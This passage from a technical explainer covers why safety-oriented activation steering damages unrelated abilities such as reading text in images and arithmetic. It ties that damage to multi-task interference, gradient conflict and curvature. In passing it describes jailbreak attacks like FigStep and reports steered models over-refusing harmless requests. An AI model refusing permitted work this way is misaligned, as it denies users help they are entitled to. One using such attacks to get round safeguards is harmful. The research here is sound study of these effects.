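# Why safety interventions on activations damage perception and other unrelated capabilities

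## What an activation intervention changes and how its cost is counted

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without retraining it. A developer finds a direction in the activations that is associated with some behaviour, such as producing harmful text or refusing a request, and then shifts the activations along that direction or removes it from them. Developers use the technique to make language models safer, but it often damages other abilities. The model may do arithmetic less well, write less coherently, or misread a picture it used to read correctly.

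One such case involves vision-language models, which take in images along with text. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) proposed ASTRA, a defence that steers these models away from harmful answers. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) ran ASTRA on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, as a baseline for a rival method. ASTRA cut the success rate of the FigStep attack from 59.3% to 14.2%. It also lowered the model's score for reading text in images from 26.9 to 18.5 out of 100, although it is not designed to target reading.

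### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of four models that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered, the list has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers. A layer doesn't overwrite the list. It computes two corrections and adds them on:

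h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Here a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and f from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running total is the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there. If a developer adds a vector at layer 14, layers 15 and up therefore process it like anything else in the stream.

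### Where a safety direction comes from

The usual method is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each set's activations at every layer and at each token that the chat format places after the instruction, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. From the resulting directions, they kept the one that best produced refusals when added and prevented them when removed, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

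Suppose activations had only two entries, with a harmful average of (5, 6) and a harmless average of (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

ASTRA's direction is also a difference of averages, but it is computed from images. Wang and colleagues took 16 images altered to break the model's safety training, found the 15 image tokens in each that contributed most to a harmful answer, and averaged the change in activation when they masked those tokens. Any such subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are also shorter, or mention chemicals more often, v partly reflects those differences.

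### Addition and removal

There are two basic edits, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

Addition: h' = h + αv

Removal: h' = h − (v·h)v

In the first, α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation the other way. Take h = (2, 1) and α = 2. Addition gives (2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6). For removal, the component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the result is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing left along v. Two more activations bring out the difference between the edits:

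| Activation h | Component along v | After addition, α = 2 | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (3.2, 2.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (5.2, −1.4) | (4, −3) |
| (3, 4) | 5 | (4.2, 5.6) | (0, 0) |

Addition moves every activation by the same vector, while removal moves each one in proportion to its component along v. Removal therefore leaves the second activation unchanged and reduces the third to zero.

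Removal would be the gentler edit for harmless inputs if they had no component along v, but in the example their average, (2, 2), has a component of 2.8. Removal moves this average to (0.32, −0.24), well away from where harmless activations normally lie. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees an activation lands somewhere meaningful once its component is removed. Removal made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense, but that model has an unusual recurrent design, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

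ASTRA is a variant of removal that tries to avoid that problem. It measures the component from the centre of many ordinary activations instead of from zero, and subtracts it only when it is positive. Wang and colleagues chose this design because, they argued, a fixed subtraction ruins performance on harmless inputs. Other methods skip the edit when a detector classifies the input as harmless.

The formulas also don't specify where the edit is applied. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer but remove it at every layer, at all token positions in both cases. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compared five steering methods. One adds a vector only at the tokens after the instruction, and another adds vectors at several consecutive layers. Two papers that both report "addition" can therefore differ greatly in how many layers and token positions they edit.

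α also doesn't mean much by itself, because the typical length of an activation varies between layers and between models. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. An added vector of length 2 is a large change where activations have length 4 (a ratio of 0.5) and a very small one where they have length 200 (a ratio of 0.01).

### How an edit reaches the image

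In most current vision-language models, image and text tokens pass through the same layers. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in LLaVA 1.5. The system crops the image to a square and cuts it into 576 patches. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a vector, and a small adapter (a single matrix in the original LLaVA of *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) converts that vector to the width the language model uses. The 576 image tokens then join the text tokens in one sequence, which is processed by the language model, the component that holds more than 95% of the parameters in the 7B version.

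Newer designs keep this plan with some changes. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token and also feeds features from several depths of the encoder into matching layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The main alternative, which *NVLM* (2024) describes, keeps image features out of the token sequence and lets the text tokens attend to them through extra cross-attention layers. Even in that design, the image information enters the text tokens' residual stream, where an edit can alter it.

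An edit can do harm at two points on this path. The first is the image tokens. When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576, with an average token, LLaVA 1.5 stopped naming the object in 72% of the cases where it had named it when describing the picture. So a small patch of tokens holds most of the model's information about a given object, and a developer who steers at all positions alters that patch along with everything else. Some edits target the image tokens on purpose. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses one vector for steering the image tokens and another for the last token.

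Neo and colleagues found that in the middle and late layers, the model moves object information from the image tokens into the last token position, from which it produces its answer. ASTRA, the method in the opening case, edits only newly generated tokens and leaves the image tokens alone. Wang and colleagues apply the edit at layer 14 in their 7B models. If Park and colleagues ran it the same way, the image tokens were unchanged, and the damage more likely occurred at the last token, where the same activation vector holds both the letters read from the image and the direction that ASTRA subtracts. This is an inference from the design, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

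### Why directions overlap

Sharing a list of numbers would do no harm if every property had its own perpendicular direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 of those, and networks appear to represent many more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small trained networks doing so and named the arrangement superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum:

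h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each f is the value of one feature, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and each w is that feature's direction. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so a readout along one direction also includes part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) works through a small example with five features in two dimensions, whose directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are only 72° apart, so when features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, a readout along direction 1 returns 1.31 instead of 1. Steering has side effects for the same reason. Adding one unit along direction 1 raises the readouts of its two neighbours by 0.31 each and lowers those of the two far features by 0.81 each, although the input has not changed.

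Real models have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so any given pair may overlap very little. Networks can also function despite the overlap because few features are present at once and a nonlinear readout can suppress small, rare interference. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that features which almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, can reuse the same dimensions because they can be distinguished by context.

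Addition activates the safety feature on every input, including a photograph of a road sign, where the feature would normally be close to zero. Interference that used to be rare therefore becomes permanent. The size of this effect in a real network has to be measured. As Shi and colleagues point out, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so nobody can look up the overlap between the features for refusing and those for reading.

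### The capability tax

The capability tax is the score before the edit minus the score after it, on a task that the edit was not meant to change. A negative tax means the score improved. For LLaVA-1.5-7B under ASTRA, the tax on reading text is 26.9 − 18.5 = 8.4 points, and the tax on the whole benchmark that includes this task is 30.5 − 28.9 = 1.6 points. Related work on training uses the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes difficulty of implementation in this tax, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is easy to implement and reduces capabilities little. The capability tax excludes engineering effort.

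Raj and Siu and colleagues both measure changes in absolute points. Siu and colleagues do so because dividing a change by the room left for improvement would give one point on a task where the model already scores 99 the same weight as 100 points on a task where it scores 0. However, absolute points don't show how large a loss is relative to the starting score. For example, a loss of 8.4 points from a starting score of 26.9 is a loss of nearly a third.

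The tax includes both answers the model withholds and abilities it loses. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga. The model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, though it presumably could still have listed the benefits. Refusing a harmless request that the model could have answered is called over-refusal. It is so common when developers add a refusal vector that Siu and colleagues left that edit out of their benchmark. Ability is lost when the model tries to answer but makes an arithmetic mistake or misreads a sign.

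The tax is easy to count on a test scored right or wrong. Say a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before the edit. Afterwards it declines 8 of those 70, gets another 5 of them wrong, and correctly answers 3 that it used to miss. Its score falls to 60, and the tax of 10 is 8 withheld plus 5 lost minus 3 gained. But a refusal can hide a loss, because the model may no longer be able to answer some of the 8 questions it declined. Partly for this reason, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, define abstention purely by what the model writes and examine separately whether the image still influences the output. It did in their experiments, though a cautious instruction caused those refusals, not an activation edit.

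The capability loss also affects the safety score. FigStep writes the harmful request as text inside an image. A model that reads such text less well is harder to attack this way, so some of ASTRA's gain on FigStep may come from the model's reduced ability to read.

### Four tests

MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary to professional level. GSM8K consists of multi-step school math word problems. Raj uses it to look for damage outside the tests used to set the steering strength.

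*MM-Vet* (2023) introduced the benchmark used in the opening case, which tests combinations of six skills: recognition, reading text, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and mathematics. It has 218 open-ended questions on 200 images, and a language model grades each answer between 0 and 1, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes. Each question is worth almost half a point of the total, so ASTRA's overall drop of 1.6 points is equivalent to three or four answers. A refusal and a misreading can both score zero, so we can't tell from the published scores how much of the 8.4-point drop came from refusals.

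POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), uses yes-or-no questions to test whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes its three sets of 3,000 questions, each split evenly between yes and no answers. The absent objects are chosen at random in one set, are common objects in another, and in the third are objects likely to appear with those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. The paper also notes that evaluators extract the answer in several ways, including searching the model's text for "yes" or "no". A careless search finds "no" inside "cannot", so a model that answered every question with "I cannot help with that" would score 50%.

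## What multi-task learning found about tasks that interfere

Multi-task learning means training one model on several tasks at once. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how these tasks interfere with each other, mostly in the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training and then keeps fixed. Steering changes the model's activations instead of its weights. In both cases, several tasks depend on the same numbers, so a change that suits one task may not suit another.

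### Why developers train tasks together

Rich Caruana argued in a 1997 paper that one model trained on several related tasks can do better than separate models trained on each, because what it learns from one task can help with the others. In *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Crawshaw (2020) adds that joint training makes better use of data, speeds up learning and reduces overfitting, the tendency to learn quirks of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere.

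In the classic multi-task design, all tasks share an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers called the shared representation. Each task also has its own small output network, or head. A chat model has no separate heads. It uses all its weights for every task, and the prompt specifies the task.

*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (Mueller, Andrews and Dredze, 2022) compared the two designs using the language model T5. With separate heads, joint training lowered the score for judging grammar from 36.2 to 30.3 and raised the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another from 61.3 to 65.0. With everything shared, the grammar score fell from 36.3 to 35.1 and the other score rose from 59.3 to 68.5. Most tasks that gained or lost in one design did the same in the other, so findings from the older networks probably have some bearing on chat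 models.

### Negative transfer and gradient conflict

Negative transfer means that joint training makes a task worse. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, give it a precise form for a target task trained alongside an extra one:

training loss = L(target) + λ L(extra)

TG(λ) = P(joint training with weight λ) − P(training on the target alone)

Each L measures the model's error on a task, λ sets how much the extra task counts, and P is performance on the target task, such as accuracy. TG is the transfer gain, and a value below zero is called negative transfer. Jiang and colleagues call negative transfer weak if a better choice of λ would avoid it, and strong if every positive λ makes the target task worse.

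The capability tax is the same kind of subtraction with the sign reversed, and the steering strength α acts much like λ. A developer can fix something like weak negative transfer by tuning α, but something like strong negative transfer requires a different steering direction or method.

The usual explanation for negative transfer is gradient conflict. A task's gradient lists how fast its loss rises as each parameter increases, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

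cos φ = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|) < 0

A small step that lowers one loss by following its gradient then raises the other.

Take a model with only two parameters, x and y, both currently zero. Up to a constant, the losses on its two tasks are:

L_A = 8x + ½cx²

L_B = −x + y + ½cx²

The curvature c sets how quickly the slopes change as x changes. At the starting point, the gradients are g_A = (8, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1). They conflict, since their inner product is −8 and their cosine is about −0.71. Ordinary training adds the gradients to get (7, 1) and steps in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, this moves the parameters to (−0.7, −0.1). Based on the slopes alone, L_A should fall by 5.6 and L_B should rise by 0.6, which is a net improvement if the two tasks count equally.

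### When conflict does harm

Conflict alone therefore does not prevent the combined loss from falling, as Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They argue that it does serious harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high. The larger gradient then dominates the step. Because of the high curvature, the gradients poorly predict how the step will change each task's loss, so the favoured task improves less than expected and the other worsens more.

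Both conditions can hold in the example, since task A's gradient has length 8, against about 1.4 for task B's, and c can take any value. With c = 1, the step lowers L_A by 5.36 and raises L_B by 0.85, a combined gain of 4.51. With c = 10, the gradients and therefore the conflict are the same, but the step lowers L_A by only 3.15 and raises L_B by 3.05, which reduces the combined gain to 0.10.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before taking the step. If g_A and g_B have a negative inner product, it replaces g_A with:

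g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

PCGrad then does the same to g_B, using the original g_A. In the example, g_A becomes (4, 4) and g_B becomes (0, 1), so the step follows their sum, (4, 5). If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad doesn't change them. Steering uses the same arithmetic to remove a direction from an activation.

| Step of size 0.1 | Change in L_A | Change in L_B | Change in the sum |
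|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, c = 1 | −5.36 | +0.85 | −4.51 |
| PCGrad, c = 1 | −3.12 | −0.02 | −3.14 |
| Ordinary, c = 10 | −3.15 | +3.05 | −0.10 |
| PCGrad, c = 10 | −2.40 | +0.70 | −1.70 |

PCGrad's projected step makes less progress than an unprojected step when curvature is low and more when it is high. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one step with two tasks. They show that the projected step does at least as well if the gradients conflict strongly enough given their difference in size, the curvature is high enough and the step is long enough.

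Yu and colleagues also reported that, on a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in each. Direct evidence for the three conditions is more limited, because they measured them together on just two robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, during the first 100 training iterations.

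### Shared capacity and aligned data

A different explanation starts from how much room the tasks have to share. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied a simple model that predicts the labels of task i as:

ŷ_i = X_i B A_i

X_i is task i's data, B is a matrix with r columns, shared by all tasks, and A_i is task i's own output vector. The shared capacity is r. If r is at least the number of tasks, B can hold each task's best solution in its own column. Each A_i then selects its task's column, and the tasks neither help nor harm each other.

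With less capacity, the tasks have to compromise. Suppose the best solutions for two tasks are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B has a single column. Each task can stretch, shrink or flip that column but can't turn it, so B can either match one solution and fail the other or fit both imperfectly. If both best solutions lie along the same line, one column can fit both equally well.

Tasks with similar solutions can still interfere if their data vary along different directions. Wu and colleagues trained a target task together with a source task, choosing two tasks whose solutions were nearly parallel (a cosine of 0.96). The source task helped when both data sets varied mostly along the same directions. Otherwise, a small amount of source data hurt the target task, and only a much larger amount helped.

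Limited capacity also has a benefit, because it forces a model to reuse what it learns across tasks. Wu and colleagues trained a text classifier on six tasks. It worked best with a shared width of 100, while the best separate models had a total width of 1,205. The shared model was more accurate than those separate models at judging film reviews (96.0% versus 76.4%) but less accurate at classifying questions by type (78.7% versus 85.7%).

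Later experiments support the link between capacity and interference. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. Among the best models of a fixed size, those that translated better into French translated worse into Chinese. Making the models up to four times as deep shifted this whole trade-off curve, so both translations could improve.

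In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where tasks start to interfere. They took two tasks from each of two families, trained a tiny network on each of the four cross-family pairs, and varied the number of shared hidden units from 1 to 20. With three units, one task reached 95% accuracy when trained with one partner and 86% with another. With six or more, all the tasks reached essentially 100% whatever the partner. They summarise this with a statistic from quantum physics that can't exceed 2 if each task's results don't depend on its partner. It averaged 2.31 with three units and 2.00 with six. They report the same pattern in language models.

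None of these models is much like a large chat model. In the simple linear model, each task gets its own column when capacity is large enough, but a chat model relies on superposition, so its features don't each get one.

### Evidence that conflict predicts little

If gradient conflict caused negative transfer, more conflict should come with more harm. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an image classifier. The target task used paintings in one experiment and quick sketches in another, and an extra task mixed the other image types. They took one joint training step from the same half-trained model each time, then compared the cosine between the tasks' gradients with the transfer gain on validation images. The correlation was weak, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed closely.

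Jiang and colleagues propose that conflict between tasks can act as regularisation, which means anything that discourages overfitting. A common form of regularisation adds a penalty on large weights. The penalty's gradient often opposes the task's, which slows progress on the training examples but may help the model do better on new ones. When they replaced the extra task with such a penalty, they saw a similar pattern. In their experiments, a widening gap between the mixed training data and the target task's test data was a better warning sign than conflict.

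In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) separated the effect of gradient conflict between tasks on training from its effect on accuracy on new examples. They chose three target tasks from an image data set and trained each with randomly chosen sets of partner tasks. More conflict was associated with worse training by several measures, including a sharper loss surface, where a small change in the weights can raise the loss a lot. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. When the target task was telling kinds of fish apart, accuracy was highest with the partners whose gradients agreed least with the target's.

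In five broader comparisons, gains and losses on new examples also appeared early in training, long before the training loss stopped falling. None of the measures tested could explain which tasks would gain or lose.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested PCGrad and several other methods built to resolve conflict between tasks. On image and robot-arm tasks, none consistently beat simply adding up the losses when that approach also used standard regularisation. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly as regularisers.

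Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In the French and Chinese experiment, the results of every special method fell on the trade-off curve they had already produced by varying the weights in a weighted sum. A developer could therefore have matched those results by choosing the weights well, and training would have been faster, since computing separate gradients cut the speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. They also found a likely explanation for the earlier reports of success. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates, a common practice, shifted the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so a special method could easily seem better only because the baseline was poorly tuned.

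This is strong evidence that conflict is not a general predictor of performance on new examples, and that projection is not a general fix. But Xin and colleagues' curve shows that tasks in a model of fixed size still trade off against each other, and that no method they tried avoids this.

### Conflict inside a language model

The work so far treats the shared weights as a single block. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, asked where in a language model the conflict sits. They worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention (they have nothing to do with the output heads above). For each head h, they computed a conflict score before any safety training:

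O(h) = (1 − cos(g_safe, g_util)) / 2

S(h) = exp(H_gen − H_safe)

C(h) = O(h) × S(h)

O measures how far the head's safety gradient opposes its gradient on general questions, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for direct opposition. S measures sensitivity, and is calculated by switching off one head at a time and ranking the heads from 0 to 1 by how much accuracy changes (H_gen) and by how much refusal of harmful prompts changes (H_safe). If a head has O = 0.6 and ranks of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for refusal, then S is 1.82 and C is 1.09. Swapping the two ranks lowers C to 0.33, although the gradients conflict just as much.

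Cai and colleagues sorted the heads into four groups of equal size and ran the same safety training on one group at a time, with the rest of the model frozen. Each run changed the same number of heads, so any difference in damage should come from which heads were trained. The training used 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The scores came from 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts, and each result below is an average over three runs.

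| Heads trained | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 87.4 | 27.8 | 47.0 |
| All | 24.2 | 20.8 | 11.6 | 38.5 |
| Random quarter | 71.4 | 75.7 | 19.4 | 43.4 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 36.2 | 68.8 | 19.0 | 27.8 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 83.8 | 77.2 | 18.8 | 47.6 |

On Qwen, training the highest-conflict heads lowered the school mathematics score by 54.8 points, compared with 7.2 for the lowest-conflict heads. Training the low-conflict heads also improved safety more, raising the average safety score from 57.3 to 81.5, compared with 77.3 for the high-conflict heads. Training every head raised the safety score further, to 88.7, but severely reduced the mathematics score. On Mistral, the choice of heads didn't affect the GSM8K score but greatly affected the MMLU score.

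The correlation between each group's average conflict score and its utility cost, meaning the points of general ability lost per point of safety gained, was 0.95 for Llama and Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. These correlations are high, but each is based on only four groups. On Qwen, the costs from highest to lowest conflict were 1.10, 1.25, 1.01 and 0.15. The conflict score separated the low-cost group from the other three but barely distinguished among those three, which all scored between about 30 and 36 on GSM8K. Given those results, it is odd that a random quarter of the heads scored 71.4.

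The kind of damage may help explain this. In the paper's sample answers, the model with every head trained often gave only a number, without writing out its working. It answered 66 instead of 81 when asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes. It also declined to work out a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes. If safety training switches a model to answering without working, scores would tend to fall into two clusters instead of declining steadily, and part of the drop would come from a changed habit or refusals rather than lost arithmetic ability. There are too few samples to tell how large that part is.

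The score also depends on the task used to compute it. When Cai and colleagues replaced the MMLU questions with 100 GSM8K problems, the lowest-conflict group was no longer the best one to train. On Llama, training that group gave a GSM8K score of 63.4, while training the next group up gave 83.4. They think this happens because other heads compensate when one is switched off in the middle of a long calculation, so important heads look unimportant in the test.

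Gradient conflict alone gave an unreliable ranking. Its correlation with the drop in overall utility was 0.96 on Llama but only 0.62 on Qwen, and its correlation with the drop in MMLU on Llama was slightly negative, at −0.13. The combined score correlated with the MMLU drop at 0.94 or higher on all three models. This fits Yu and colleagues' point that gradient direction isn't enough, although sensitivity here is the measured effect of switching off a head, not curvature.

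The high-conflict heads lay mainly between layers 10 and 25, a range that includes layer 14, where ASTRA steers. This overlap is suggestive at best, because Cai and colleagues trained only the query matrices, which determine what a head looks for, and left out the feed-forward networks, which hold most of the weights.

### Projecting safety updates away from capabilities

PCGrad treats tasks as equals and adjusts both gradients. A developer who adds safety training to a finished model has a more lopsided aim, which is to change the model's response to harmful requests and leave everything else alone. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, therefore project only the safety gradient. They compute gradients on small samples of general data, build from them a set of perpendicular unit vectors U, and subtract whatever part of the safety gradient lies in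 the space those vectors span:

g̃_safe = g_safe − U(Uᵀ g_safe)

The method subtracts the component along g_ref even when safety and capability agree, so it also misses chances to improve both. Its justification is a first-order approximation. For a small change Δ in the weights, the loss on a sample of general data changes by about g_ref · Δ, and the projection makes that product zero.

In the two-parameter example, let task A be safety and task B the capability to protect. The projected safety gradient is (4, 4), and a step of 0.1 moves the parameters to (−0.4, −0.4). Based on the slope of L_B alone, this step should not change the loss, but the loss rises by 0.08 when c = 1 and by 0.8 when c = 10. Projection removes the damage due to the slope but not the damage due to curvature. Sun and colleagues state the same limit for their guarantee, which is local and covers the chosen samples,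 not every later test.

They tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B with two standard stages of safety training, one after the other:

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly altered text) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
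| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Projection involved trade-offs. It restored nearly all of the loss in following instructions and about half of the loss on altered text, but it lowered the MMLU score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 14.4 of the 24 points lost in following instructions but lowered a safety score on real user requests from 59.4 to 45.8.

The choice of reference data determined which abilities the method protected. In a test with one stage of training, the score on short factual questions was 1.9 with a gradient from helpfulness data and 3.2 with one from truthfulness data. The truthfulness gradient scored lower on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers (87.5 against 88.7), and using both gradients gave the best balance. None of the reference data contained images, so the same method applied to a vision-language model would not explicitly protect its ability to read a road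 sign.

The reference gradients also went out of date. Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps in that test. When they computed them only once, the score for factual questions fell to 1.5, about the same as with no projection.

These gains seem to contradict Kurin and Xin because they come from a different comparison. Ordinary safety training includes few or no general questions, so projection uses information that the baseline lacks. When Cai and colleagues trained every head in Llama, PCGrad with the 500 MMLU questions as its reference raised the GSM8K score from 20.8 to 71.0, with hardly any loss of safety. A fair baseline would be a weighted sum of losses that includes general data, with the weights tuned over many values. Sun and colleagues mixed in 10,000 general examples, which left the StrongReject score at 73.2, but they report only one mixture.

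### From weights to activations

Some multi-task methods already work with activations. Kurin and colleagues note that for three of the methods they tested, the software computes each task's gradient with respect to the last shared activation, because this usually takes less computation than using all the weights. Conflict between these gradients is defined the same way. Each gradient gives the rate at which a capability's loss would change if the activation moved, so its inner product with a small steering edit estimates how much the edit would increase that loss.

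That estimate and Yu and colleagues' warning about curvature are safer to apply to steering than any claim about transfer, because both follow from calculus and not from a theory of learning. The warning matters more for steering, if anything, because training takes many small steps and can correct errors after each one, while a developer usually adds a steering vector at full strength and the model has no chance to adapt.

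The evidence against conflict as a predictor is somewhat weaker for steering edits, for the same reason. Conflict can help in training because it discourages overfitting, but a steering edit involves no learning and so has no obvious equivalent of that benefit. The results of Jiang and Mueller still matter in practice, because a gradient computed on training examples may not describe what happens on new ones. A developer should therefore compute it on fresh inputs like those the model will receive in use.

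The null-space constraint on steering vectors takes the same form as projection in multi-task learning, and it also depends on the reference data. The capacity explanation is harder to apply to steering. A larger model may have learned to keep its tasks further apart, but a safety direction is computed from averages, without regard to that separation. Measurements are needed to tell whether larger models lose less capability at the same relative steering strength.

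The most consistent finding is that the damage is uneven, so a small average loss is weak evidence that any particular ability has survived. The same joint training improved one language task and harmed another. Safety training lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 67 points but left its MMLU score within a point of where it started. ASTRA likewise lowered LLaVA's score on reading text much more than its overall benchmark score.

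## Estimating the damage from gradients and curvature

A developer can estimate how much a steering vector will damage performance on a task by measuring how steeply the task's loss slopes along the vector and how fast that slope changes. The two-parameter example used the same calculation for a training step, but here an activation takes the place of the weights.

### The estimate for addition

Let L be a task's loss as a function of the activation h at the layer where the developer steers. If v has length 1 and the developer adds αv, a second-order Taylor expansion gives:

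L(h + αv) − L(h) ≈ α(g·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast each entry of g changes as each entry of the activation changes. The numbers s = g·v and k = vᵀHv are the slope and curvature of the loss along v. If s is positive, weak steering along v worsens performance on the task.

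The slope is the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and v, so the angle alone doesn't determine it. If two tasks' gradients both have a cosine of 0.3 with v, but their lengths are 0.1 and 1, the slopes are 0.03 and 0.3. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that gradient conflict in attention heads predicted damage more reliably when they combined it with sensitivity.

With 4,096 entries in an activation, the full Hessian has almost 17 million, but the developer needs only one number from it. Measuring the loss at strengths −δ, 0 and δ, for some small δ, is enough:

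s ≈ [L(δ) − L(−δ)] / 2δ

k ≈ [L(δ) + L(−δ) − 2L(0)] / δ²

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses the slope term to motivate its forecasting method. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) and *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) present methods that choose edits by minimising a quantity with the same form as the curvature term.

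The estimate applies to the loss rather than the score. For a language model, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the correct answer is still the most probable. The capability tax can therefore stay at zero while the loss rises, then appear quite suddenly when wrong answers become more probable than correct ones.

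### What determines the curvature

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, worked out this curvature for the behaviour being steered. Their loss is the cross-entropy of a token that opens the desired response, such as the "I" that begins "I can't help with that". For steering at α = 1, their Hessian splits into two parts:

H = JᵀCJ + R

J describes how a small change in the activation changes the score of each possible next token. C is the covariance matrix of the model's next-token probabilities. The product vᵀJᵀCJv is the variance of the score changes that steering causes, weighted by those probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero if steering raises every token's score equally, since the probabilities then stay the same. R comes from the non-linearity of the later layers and can have either sign. According to Azizi and colleagues, the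 variance term typically dominates, which is a reason to expect positive curvature but doesn't guarantee it.

They then estimated how much curvature varies between directions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours and three layers per model. In each of the 36 combinations, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. A small part of a steering vector can therefore produce most of its curvature. Suppose 2% of v's squared length lies along a direction with curvature 10 and the rest along directions with curvature 0.01. The total is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21, and the 2% contributes 95% of it.

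These figures are for the loss on the steered behaviour, and the loss on arithmetic or reading could be steep in other directions. Azizi and colleagues argue that the steep directions mostly reflect the later layers, which every task uses. When they changed the set of target tokens for one behaviour at one layer, the new steep directions overlapped substantially with the old ones (an average cosine of 0.61). This partly supports their argument, but both sets of tokens measured the same behaviour.

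### Addition as a change of bias

A layer's last step usually multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W and may add a constant vector b, called a bias. The layer adds the result to the residual stream. If the developer also adds αv at every token position, the layer's contribution becomes:

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

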